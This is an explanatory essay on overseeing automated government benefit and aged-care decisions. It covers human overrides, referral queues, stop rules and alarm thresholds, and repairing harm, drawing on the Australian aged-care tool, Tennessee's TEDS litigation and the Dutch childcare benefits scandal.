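The Ombudsman found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Public information did not adequately explain how answers led to results, and the department had not complied with two of the Robodebt royal commission's recommendations, on transparency and independent auditing. The Ombudsman said that without more transparency, the tool was a "technological black box". A year earlier, an official had written in an internal email that it was not a black box, because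 independent experts could examine the algorithm. Both can be right, because experts may be able to examine a formula that the public can't see. The department released information about the algorithm on 6 October 2026, but the Ombudsman wasn't sure that outside experts could use it to reproduce a result.

The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let the deciding official replace a result that was clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department noted the recommendation and pointed to its narrower escalation route. It defended the tool by citing the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

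In late November a Senate committee similarly called, in its interim report, for immediate changes to the law so that assessors could override the algorithm, according to Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026). The Inspector-General of Aged Care had told the inquiry that flaws in the tool, long waits and higher prices were among several features of the program that often sped up people's decline (*Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry*, 2026).

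The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. An independent review of how the tool sets funding and priority is due in the first half of that year.

Neither side has shown how often the tool is wrong. The Ombudsman did not test whether the tool's clinical results were correct. An opinion article in Aged Care Insite argues that the tool combines 11 clinical tests, each with its own errors, and that these errors compound. They may, but errors in different directions can also cancel out. To find out how often the tool is wrong, the department could have pairs of independent clinicians reassess a random sample of people. This would also show how much human assessors disagree, which is the problem the government wanted to solve.

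### What an override can fix and what it can bring back

An override is most useful when the tool has no way to record something important about a person's case. No form has a question for every illness or family situation, and an assessor who has spent up to three hours with someone may have learned something important that the form leaves out. She can judge the case much better than a reviewer who has two minutes and the program's figures. Letting her change the result would also add little time, which matters because about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, according to *Aged care single assessment system*, a report by Australia's national auditor, the ANAO.

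The alternative, letting assessors change only the inputs, can lead to false records. Suppose an assessor thinks a man with motor neurone disease needs level 6, but the tool gives him level 4. If she can't change the level, she may be tempted to record that he can no longer wash himself, though he still can. He would then get the care he needs, but his record would be false. When the department later uses such records to improve the algorithm, it would draw the wrong conclusion from his case and wouldn't know that she disagreed with the result.

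Overrides can also bring back the inconsistency that the government complained about, since some assessors may be more generous than others. Families who argue well or have a provider's help may get more than people who accept the first answer. Providers who want higher levels and managers who want lower costs might put pressure on assessors. When funding is limited, an undeserved upgrade for one person can mean a longer wait for someone else.

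The Senate's bill would let assessors act when the tool has underestimated a person's needs or priority, according to Aged Care Insite. An override that can only raise an assessment protects people from assessments that are too low, but it leaves those that are too high in place and raises spending. That may be sensible if underestimating needs does more harm than overestimating them, but the agency should estimate the cost in advance.

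The best answer to the risk of inconsistency is to supervise overrides instead of banning them. For each override, the assessor should record which fact the tool omitted or handled incorrectly, what evidence supports that fact and what result she would give instead. An upward change can take effect immediately. A downward change should require a second official's agreement, and the person affected should have a chance to respond.

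The Australian department already had part of such a system. Its software prompted assessors for a reason whenever they used the remaining override, and the department planned to monitor overrides from 1 November 2025. The monitoring was meant to find and discourage uses outside the department's guidance, but the same records could help an agency find faults in the tool.

Suppose an agency completes 10,000 assessments a month and its assessors override the tool's result in 300. In 120 of these, the reason is a rapidly progressing illness. Independent clinicians reassess 50 of the 120 without knowing which result came from the tool, and they agree with the assessor in 45. The tool evidently handles such illnesses badly, so the agency adds a question about how fast the person is declining, changes the rule and tests it. Future patients with these illnesses then get the right result without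 needing an assessor to override the tool.

Another 80 of the overrides come from a single office that completed 500 assessments, a rate of 16 percent compared with 2.3 percent elsewhere. The clinicians examine 40 of these and agree with only ten, so the agency retrains the office's staff and checks whether they are under outside pressure. If the clinicians had agreed with 35, the office might serve a population that the tool doesn't fit.

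The audit must also include cases without an override, because examining only the 300 overrides would miss people who needed one and didn't get it. Suppose the clinicians re-decide a random 200 of the other 9,700 cases and find that six needed an override. At that rate, 3 percent, about 290 people a month would be missed.

A target for the override rate would undermine human control. Assessors who must keep overrides below 3 percent will stop overriding near the end of the month, even when a case requires it. An override rate of zero is a warning sign, since staff may be afraid to disagree with the tool.

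### Choosing which cases to refer

An override helps only when an official sees the case. In a fully automated system, the agency therefore has to decide which cases the program will refer. Suppose Anna's agency decides 10,000 housing-allowance cases a month and refers these:

| Reason for referral | Cases a month |
|---|---|
| Missing, conflicting or implausible data | 500 |
| An element that needs judgement, such as a disputed household | 300 |
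| A proposed refusal, cut or termination | 900 |
| The claimant asks for a person or writes in the free-text field | 400 |
| Random selection | 100 |

The total is 2,200, but some cases appear more than once, which leaves 1,800 different cases. If each takes half an hour, officials need 900 hours a month. An official has about 120 hours a month for casework, so the agency needs seven and a half officials.

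The team has six people, who can handle 1,440 of the 1,800 cases that arrive each month, so the queue grows by 360 a month. After a year, 4,320 cases are waiting, which is three months' work for the whole team.

An agency in this position may be tempted to take shortcuts. It could cut the time for each case from 30 to 24 minutes, which would in theory clear the queue, but officials would miss more errors. It could let the program's proposed refusal take effect if no official has looked at it within a month, but that would fully automate the cases that most need a person. Or it could drop the random sample, since no claimant is waiting for it, but it would lose its best chance of finding unexpected faults.

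The agency should decide in advance what happens while people wait. Existing payments should continue unless the law forbids it, and households receiving no payment should go first. The agency can also pay the undisputed part of a new claim. Suppose 100 of Anna's 650 euros in rent is for a parking space, and it is unclear whether the Act covers that. She is entitled to at least 320 euros either way, so the program can pay that now and leave the other 80 to an official. Continuing payments will create some overpayments. If the agency caused the delay and the person gave it correct information, it has good reason to waive them where the law allows.

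The agency should then look at what is filling the queue. Perhaps 200 of the data problems come from employers who pay two months' wages in one calendar month, as Anna's did. If the agency starts collecting the period each wage covers, officials no longer need to review those cases. The remaining 1,600 cases take 800 hours, and a seventh official would bring the available time to 840 hours. If the queue still grows, the agency can start fewer checks on its own initiative, as HMRC did when it restarted its travel-data programme with 50 enquiries a week.

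### Why a system's confidence is not enough

Letting the program refer uncertain cases to a person seems simpler. A learned model can give a probability for each answer, and the agency could refer every case where that probability is below 90 percent.

This doesn't work at all for hand-written rules. The program that counted the wages of Anna's son gave no sign of uncertainty because it was following its instructions exactly. A model trained on past decisions may report high confidence when it repeats a mistake that officials used to make regularly. Neither program can detect from its own calculations that a register entry is wrong.

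A model's probabilities can be well calibrated overall even when many of its decisions about one group are wrong. Suppose a model is more than 90 percent confident in 9,000 of 10,000 cases, with an average confidence of 97 percent, and 270 of those 9,000 decisions are wrong. That 3 percent error rate matches the model's average confidence. But 100 of the errors fall among 200 households with shared custody, so half of those households get a wrong decision. No official reviews these households' cases, because the model is confident about all of them.

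A model's low confidence is still a useful reason to refer a case, but the agency also needs reasons that don't depend on its confidence, such as contradictory records, the severity of the outcome, a request from the claimant and random selection.

### Who can stop the system

None of these controls limits the damage quickly if a fault affects thousands of people. To do that, the system's owner needs both the authority and the technical means to stop automated decisions. If only the supplier can turn off the program, the owner has to wait for the supplier to respond, so the contract should let the agency turn it off itself. A deputy should have the same power when the owner is away, and both should practise using it.

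The switch should work separately for each kind of decision, because stopping everything may be impractical. Deciding all 10,000 of the agency's monthly cases by hand would take 5,000 hours, but its six officials have 720 in total. People with simple claims would wait months because of a fault that might affect only refusals. With separate controls, the agency can suspend refusals and cuts while the program continues to pay people whose entitlement is clear.

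Australia's employment department used a partial stop of this kind on a computer system that helped enforce the conditions job seekers must meet to keep their benefits. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* says that on 24 September 2024 the department paused cancellations under one section of the law, after 45 job seekers had lost their benefits automatically under that section. Two months later, department staff told the Ombudsman's office about potentially unlawful cancellations under another section. Whoever stops one kind of decision should therefore have related decisions checked immediately for the same fault.

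## Detecting errors, stopping the system and repairing the harm

How many people a fault harms depends on how long it runs. Take a system that makes 2,000 decisions a day and wrongly refuses or cuts a payment in 3 percent of them because of one fault:

```
people wrongly affected = decisions a day × error rate × days until stopped

2,000 × 0.03 × 60 days = 3,600 people
2,000 × 0.03 ×  6 days =   360 people
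```

The full response time runs from the first wrong decision until the agency has noticed the error, stopped the system and paid each person what they are owed. If everyone gets their money 30 days after the stop, the 3,600 people in the slow case wait 60 days on average, or 216,000 days in total. The 360 people in the fast case wait 33 days on average, or 11,880 days in total. Stopping ten times sooner therefore cuts the total waiting time by a factor of 18. If each person is short by 3 euros a day, as Anna Berg was when she received 310 euros a month instead of 400, the total shortfall is 648,000 euros in the slow case and about 36,000 euros in the fast case.

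Halving the error rate in the slow case would leave 1,800 people waiting 60 days each. Stopping after 30 days instead of 60 would also leave 1,800 people waiting, but for only 45 days. An agency that can't make its program any more accurate can still greatly reduce the harm by noticing faults sooner.

### Signals and how soon they arrive

The table lists several ways an agency can learn of a fault. The delays are plausible guesses, and the last column shows how many people the same fault would have harmed by the time the agency learned of it.

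| Signal | Delay | People harmed by then |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test cases, run before each day's decisions | None | 0 |
| A jump in refusals | 1 day | 60 |
| Experts re-decide a daily sample | 4 days | 240 |
| Calls and complaints | 14 days | 840 |
| Reversals on appeal | 114 days | 6,840 |

The fastest check detects only a narrow range of errors. Every morning the program decides a few hundred stored cases, and staff hold the day's decisions if a result is wrong, such as 310 euros for Anna. This catches an update that has broken something, but it won't catch a change in the meaning of a register's field unless the register also holds a few invented people whose records reach the program in the same way as real ones.

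Refusals are easy to count. If the program normally refuses 200 people a day, chance alone will usually keep the number between about 175 and 225, so a fault that adds 60 refusals should stand out on the first day. Refusals also vary with weekdays and month-ends, so it is better to compare similar days. A fault present since launch causes no jump, so for the first few months the agency has to compare the program's refusals with those that officials made in similar cases. It should also watch the average award, since a fault may reduce payments without causing any refusals.

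Complaints take longer because people first have to receive a letter or miss a payment. The reasons callers give are more useful than the number of calls. Ten people asking in one week why their child's wages count would reveal Anna's problem, provided the staff who answer the phone can report it to someone who understands the rules.

### Setting the alarm and the stop rule

The agency needs to set the alarm for the re-decided sample above the number of errors found on an ordinary day. Suppose 1 percent of decisions are normally wrong for unrelated reasons, and experts re-decide 100 randomly chosen decisions each day. An alarm set at four errors would go off by chance about once every 54 days, and one set at five about once every 290 days, so the agency chooses five.

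Suppose a fault then raises the share of wrong decisions by 3 percentage points, to 4 percent. The experts have a 37 percent chance of finding five or more errors on any one day, and a 94 percent chance of doing so at least once in six days.

Small faults take longer to find. If the error rate only doubles, to 2 percent, the daily alarm takes about 20 days on average to go off. The agency can add a weekly alarm set at 14 errors in 700 cases. It would go off by chance about once in 80 weeks at the normal error rate of 1 percent, and in more than half of weeks at 2 percent.

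At half an hour per case, re-deciding 100 cases a day takes 50 hours of work, or about seven people. If they fall two weeks behind, the fault harms another 840 people before anyone looks at the first wrong decision.

The agency should agree on what follows an alarm before launch, when nobody yet has a backlog or a reputation to protect. A stop rule might read:

1. After any alarm, experts check the same day whether the errors share a cause. The agency holds new refusals and cuts until they have finished.
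2. If an error would recur in every similar case, one confirmed example is enough to stop all decisions of that kind.
3. After two unexplained alarms in a week, all automated refusals and cuts stop.
4. If nobody has investigated an alarm within 24 hours, the program stops issuing refusals and cuts by itself.

The system's named owner can stop it sooner. Awards continue during a stop, so a false alarm takes up some staff time and causes a few days' delay in stopping payments. An agency that finds even this too much can raise the alarm level, but it should first calculate how many more people a real fault would then harm.

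### Why appeals are a poor alarm

Someone wrongly refused on the first day might get the letter on day 4, appeal on day 24 and win on day 114. By then the fault has harmed 6,840 people. Most of them may never appeal, because they are ill, don't understand the letter or assume the agency is right. When someone does win, the official usually corrects that person's file and closes it.

TennCare, Tennessee's Medicaid program, provides health insurance to about 1.7 million people, most of whom have low incomes or disabilities. In 2019 it launched TEDS, an eligibility system built by the consultancy Deloitte, which applies coded rules to people's records and can decide cases without an official. People who had lost their coverage brought a class action, *A.M.C. v. Smith*. On 26 August 2024, after a five-day trial, Judge Waverly Crenshaw of the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee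 found for them on most of the 15 questions before him (*Memorandum Opinion*, 2024).

Two of the plaintiffs, Michael Hill and Kerry Vaughn, qualified through a category for adults disabled since before the age of 22. When TennCare moved their records into TEDS, the system put both in a different category, which counts more of a person's income, and then classed their income as too high. Both appealed in May 2019, and TennCare corrected their cases eleven months later, on 21 April 2020. TennCare had handled a single fault through separate appeals, and the data that identify people in this category did not load properly until April 2023.

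The state argued that TEDS was designed to consider every category, and that the wrong results came from bad data, staff mistakes or other defects. Crenshaw replied that TennCare was responsible for the mistakes of its system and its staff. Distinguishing rule errors from data errors helps an agency find a fault, but it did not give TennCare a defence in this case.

Until December 2022, TennCare's termination notices cited a 95-page set of rules instead of the provision that applied. More than 179,000 people received such a notice. The official in charge of eligibility admitted that federal law required a specific citation, but said that other changes to the system had seemed more urgent. TennCare also wrote in every notice that it had considered the person for different kinds of coverage, so Hill's sister, who handled his case, believed that TennCare had already checked the category he belonged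 in.

The notices also left out two remedies. People could appeal late if they had a good reason, and they had 90 days after losing coverage to send missing documents and have it restored from the date it ended. TennCare omitted both on purpose because it thought people would otherwise put off replying. The state offered no convincing evidence for this worry, though it isn't absurd, and Crenshaw ruled that the omissions violated the constitutional right to due process.

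Even people who appealed on time might not get a hearing. TennCare's lawyers first looked for a "valid factual dispute" and closed appeals in which they found none. Samantha Turner's two older children went without coverage because of a defect in TEDS. She told the agency that she, her husband and their baby had coverage, so the other two should have it too. TennCare wrote to ask what mistake she thought it had made, and closed both appeals when it received no answer by the deadline. Crenshaw held that she was plainly disputing how the law applied to her family and was entitled to a hearing. She probably could not have been more specific, since only TennCare could have known about the defect.

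Between March 2019 and October 2022, TennCare received 88,604 timely appeals about lost coverage. It resolved 74,629 of them, or 84 percent, in the person's favour without a hearing. Some people won after sending in a late form, so this figure isn't an error rate. But an agency that concedes five out of six appeals should look for common causes, and TennCare was slow to fix the ones it knew about.

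The state won some points. Crenshaw did not require notices to explain why a person fails to qualify under each of more than 40 categories, and the plaintiffs had offered no argument on that point. A temporary federal waiver also excused TennCare from the usual 90-day limit for deciding appeals.

The US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee ruled that the state had broken the law but left the remedy for later. That September, its *Agreed Order Granting Motion to Alter or Amend the Judgment* (2024) confirmed that the decision was neither final nor appealable. The court had told the two sides to try mediation, with a hearing on remedies if that failed, according to *A.M.C. v. Smith, Middle District of Tennessee*, a page by the plaintiffs' lawyers at the Tennessee Justice Center.

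### Notices that let people find the error

A useful notice gives the section of the Act, the facts the program used, their source and the calculation. Anna's might read: "Household income: 1,700 euros, of which you earned 1,400 and your son 300." She may not know section 5, but she can ask whether her son's wages should count. If the notice gave only the total of 1,700 euros, she couldn't tell from it that his wages had been included.

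An agency could also check its letters by computer before sending them. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) presents such a check for CalFresh, California's version of SNAP. A language model turns the eligibility rules into formal logic. Other software records the facts of the case and the reason given in the letter, and a solver tests whether that reason is compatible with the rules. If it isn't, the solver identifies the provisions that conflict.

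The check found notices that looked complete to a reader but did not meet the legal requirements. The decision behind such a notice may still be right, since the check tests only the stated reason. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla took their 50 cases from published appeal decisions, so the sample excludes people who never appealed. Lawyers would also have to check the model's version of the rules, as with any generated code.

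### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority received warnings for years before it stopped falsely accusing parents of childcare benefit fraud. An early estimate put the number of parents wrongly accused between 2005 and 2019 at about 26,000, and many had to repay tens of thousands of euros.

The benefit covered between a third and 96 percent of the cost of childcare, depending on income and the number of children, and parents had to pay the rest. If a parent had missed a signature, failed to report a change in income or not paid the full contribution, the authority could demand the whole benefit back. For example, if a family received 12,000 euros and paid only 1,000 of the 1,500 it should have contributed, the authority would claim back the full 12,000 over a shortfall of 500. The governing Act of 2005 had no hardship clause. The Council of State, which hears final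 appeals in such cases, upheld this strict reading until October 2019, when it decided that the authority could consider proportionality in each case.

From 2013 the authority also used a learned model to score applications for risk. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications but couldn't see why those applications had scored so high. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that using this input was unlawful and discriminatory.

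However, officials chose many of the targets themselves. A special team investigated childminding agencies and treated their clients as suspects, assuming without figures to support it that 80 percent were fraudulent. A judge found no fraud at an agency in Eindhoven in 2012, and visits to 16 of its childminders in November 2013 found none either. In April 2014 the authority nevertheless classified 317 of the agency's clients as fraudsters, almost all of whom had dual nationality. Officials could also label a parent's conduct as deliberate or grossly negligent. This excluded the parent from the standard repayment plan, under which people paid what they could for two years and the authority then stopped collecting the rest.

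The software therefore explains only part of the harm. The model influenced which parents officials checked and directed suspicion at people without Dutch citizenship. Under the law as the courts read it, small mistakes led to ruinous debts. Officials decided to suspect whole groups and refuse payment plans. With a perfectly fair model, the authority would have ruined a different set of parents under the same rule. Switching the model off would have ended one form of discrimination, but parents would still have owed their debts.

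The warnings came early and from several directions:

- **2010:** the House of Representatives asked the government to recover money from fraudulent agencies and spare parents who had acted in good faith. The minister replied that this was legally impossible.
- **2014 to 2016:** an employee who handled objections told his supervisor several times that the authority was treating parents unfairly.
- **2017:** Sandra Palmen, an in-house lawyer, reported that the benefits department was acting unlawfully. In August the National Ombudsman recommended compensation for the parents in the Eindhoven case.
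- **September 2018:** journalists brought the affair to public attention.
- **March 2020:** an official committee recommended extending compensation from about 300 parents to others whom the authority had treated with the same bias.

The Eindhoven parents waited more than three years for the Ombudsman's report, and others waited nearly six years for the committee to recommend compensating them. Robodebt ran for more than four years before the Australian government conceded, whereas HMRC changed its Child Benefit checks within weeks. None of the Dutch warnings required technical monitoring. The missing safeguard was a rule requiring somebody to stop collecting debts while an independent person investigated a warning.

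The government promised each wronged parent at least 30,000 euros a few weeks before it resigned over the affair in January 2021. About 69,000 parents applied, and by 2025 the government had recognised roughly 40,000 as victims, though many were still waiting for a decision on further losses. The number rose so far above the first estimate partly because the scheme came to cover more kinds of mistreatment, and partly because the authority didn't know whom it had harmed.

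### Giving notice or acting at once

Wrong decisions do less damage if people can object before they lose benefits. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before the government stops someone's welfare payments, because a person cut off by mistake may have nothing to live on while waiting for a decision. Members of TennCare, Tennessee's Medicaid program, keep their coverage during an appeal if they file it within 20 days.

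The argument against notice is that a fraudster can use the time to take more money and disappear. For example, between 2007 and 2013, more than 800 Bulgarians registered briefly at Dutch addresses, claimed backdated allowances and wrongly received about four million euros. The authority checked the claims only after paying them, when the claimants had already left the country, so sending notice to their Dutch addresses would have recovered nothing.

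Suppose an agency plans to stop 1,000 people's payments of 400 euros a month, and 900 of those people are ineligible. Giving 20 days' notice costs 240,000 euros in payments to the 900. Without notice, the 100 eligible people lose their payments for, say, 110 days until they win an appeal. If half of them would have answered a notice in time, stopping payments at once withholds about 73,000 euros that they would otherwise have received. If a wrongful stop counts as four times as harmful as a wrongful payment, as before, that is equivalent to 293,000 euros in wrongful payments, so giving notice does less harm. If fewer than about 83 of the 1,000 people were eligible, stopping payments at once would do less harm.

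Suspected fraud can justify holding a payment immediately when the evidence is very strong or the money could be lost in one payment. If 50 claimants' bank details all change to the same account overnight, the agency should hold those payments at once and then phone the claimants. The hold should expire after a few days unless an official confirms it.

Delaying a new claim also usually does less harm than stopping a payment someone already relies on. The Dutch authority could have prevented much of the Bulgarian fraud by checking backdated claims before paying them, and a genuine claimant who has already managed without that money can usually wait another week. Instead, parliament demanded stricter enforcement, and the authority set up the anti-fraud drive that hit parents already relying on childcare benefit.

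### Repairing every case

Once the system has stopped, the agency has to fix the fault and repair the harm already done to people. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) argues that a successful challenge should lead to remedies for both the outcome and the rule behind it. The repair for a fault in an automated system has six steps.

1. **Freeze the adverse effects.** The agency suspends debt collection, penalties and pending terminations for everyone who might be affected, before it knows exactly who they are. Tennessee had an accidental example. Federal pandemic rules suspended most removals from Medicaid between March 2020 and April 2023, which limited the damage while TEDS still had known defects.

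2. **Find everyone from the decision logs.** For each decision, the log should hold the data used and their source, the version of the rules, the intermediate amounts, the result and the letter sent. Anna's agency can then list every household with an earner under 18 since the fault began and run the corrected program on all of them. TennCare couldn't do this for one of its faults. It had merged DiJuana Davis's family with another family that had the same case number in the old system, so her letters went to the wrong address. It had no way of knowing whom else it had put in the wrong household, and relied on those people to appeal or reapply. An agency with poor logs should search for other traces, such as returned letters, and contact anyone who could be affected.

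3. **Reverse the decisions without requiring an application.** People who didn't appeal the first time are unlikely to fill in a form now. Davis learned that her family had lost coverage only when she phoned TennCare's call centre, and the person who answered wrongly told her that she could only apply again. If the correction shows that some households received too much, the agency should leave those cases to an official instead of sending automatic bills for its own mistake. Very large reversals take time even under a court order. Steele (2026), in *Fla. Court Won't Pause Restoration Of Medicaid Benefits*, reports that a federal court refused in March 2026 to pause an order restoring Medicaid to more than a million people in Florida, but gave the state longer to do it.

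4. **Pay what is owed.** This includes arrears, interest and compensation for losses that arrears don't cover. TennCare restored Davis's coverage for the weeks she had missed, but she had already lost her place for an operation. By the time she could book it again, she was pregnant and couldn't have it, and she suffered serious complications that the operation would have prevented. Assessing such losses one by one is slow. At 40 hours per case, 40,000 cases would keep 1,000 officials busy for a year. A flat sum is faster but gives too much to some people and far too little to anyone who lost a home. A sensible compromise is to pay a flat minimum quickly and let people claim more if they lost more.

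5. **Correct the linked records.** A false fraud label may have reached a debt collector, the tax office or another agency, and each needs a correction. The repair can also create new errors. If Anna receives six months' arrears of 540 euros in one payment, another benefit's program may count it all as that month's income, just as the first program did with her two wages. The payment record should show which months the money belongs to.

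6. **Publish the cause.** The notice should explain what went wrong, between which dates, how many people it affected and how to check whether one is among them. The agency also has to correct what it told people earlier. TennCare once wrote to 5,238 people that they could have a hearing only if they thought it had made a mistake about a fact. It changed the wording after a court hearing in March 2022 but never sent those people a corrected notice, so anyone who had given up because of the old one had no reason to try again.
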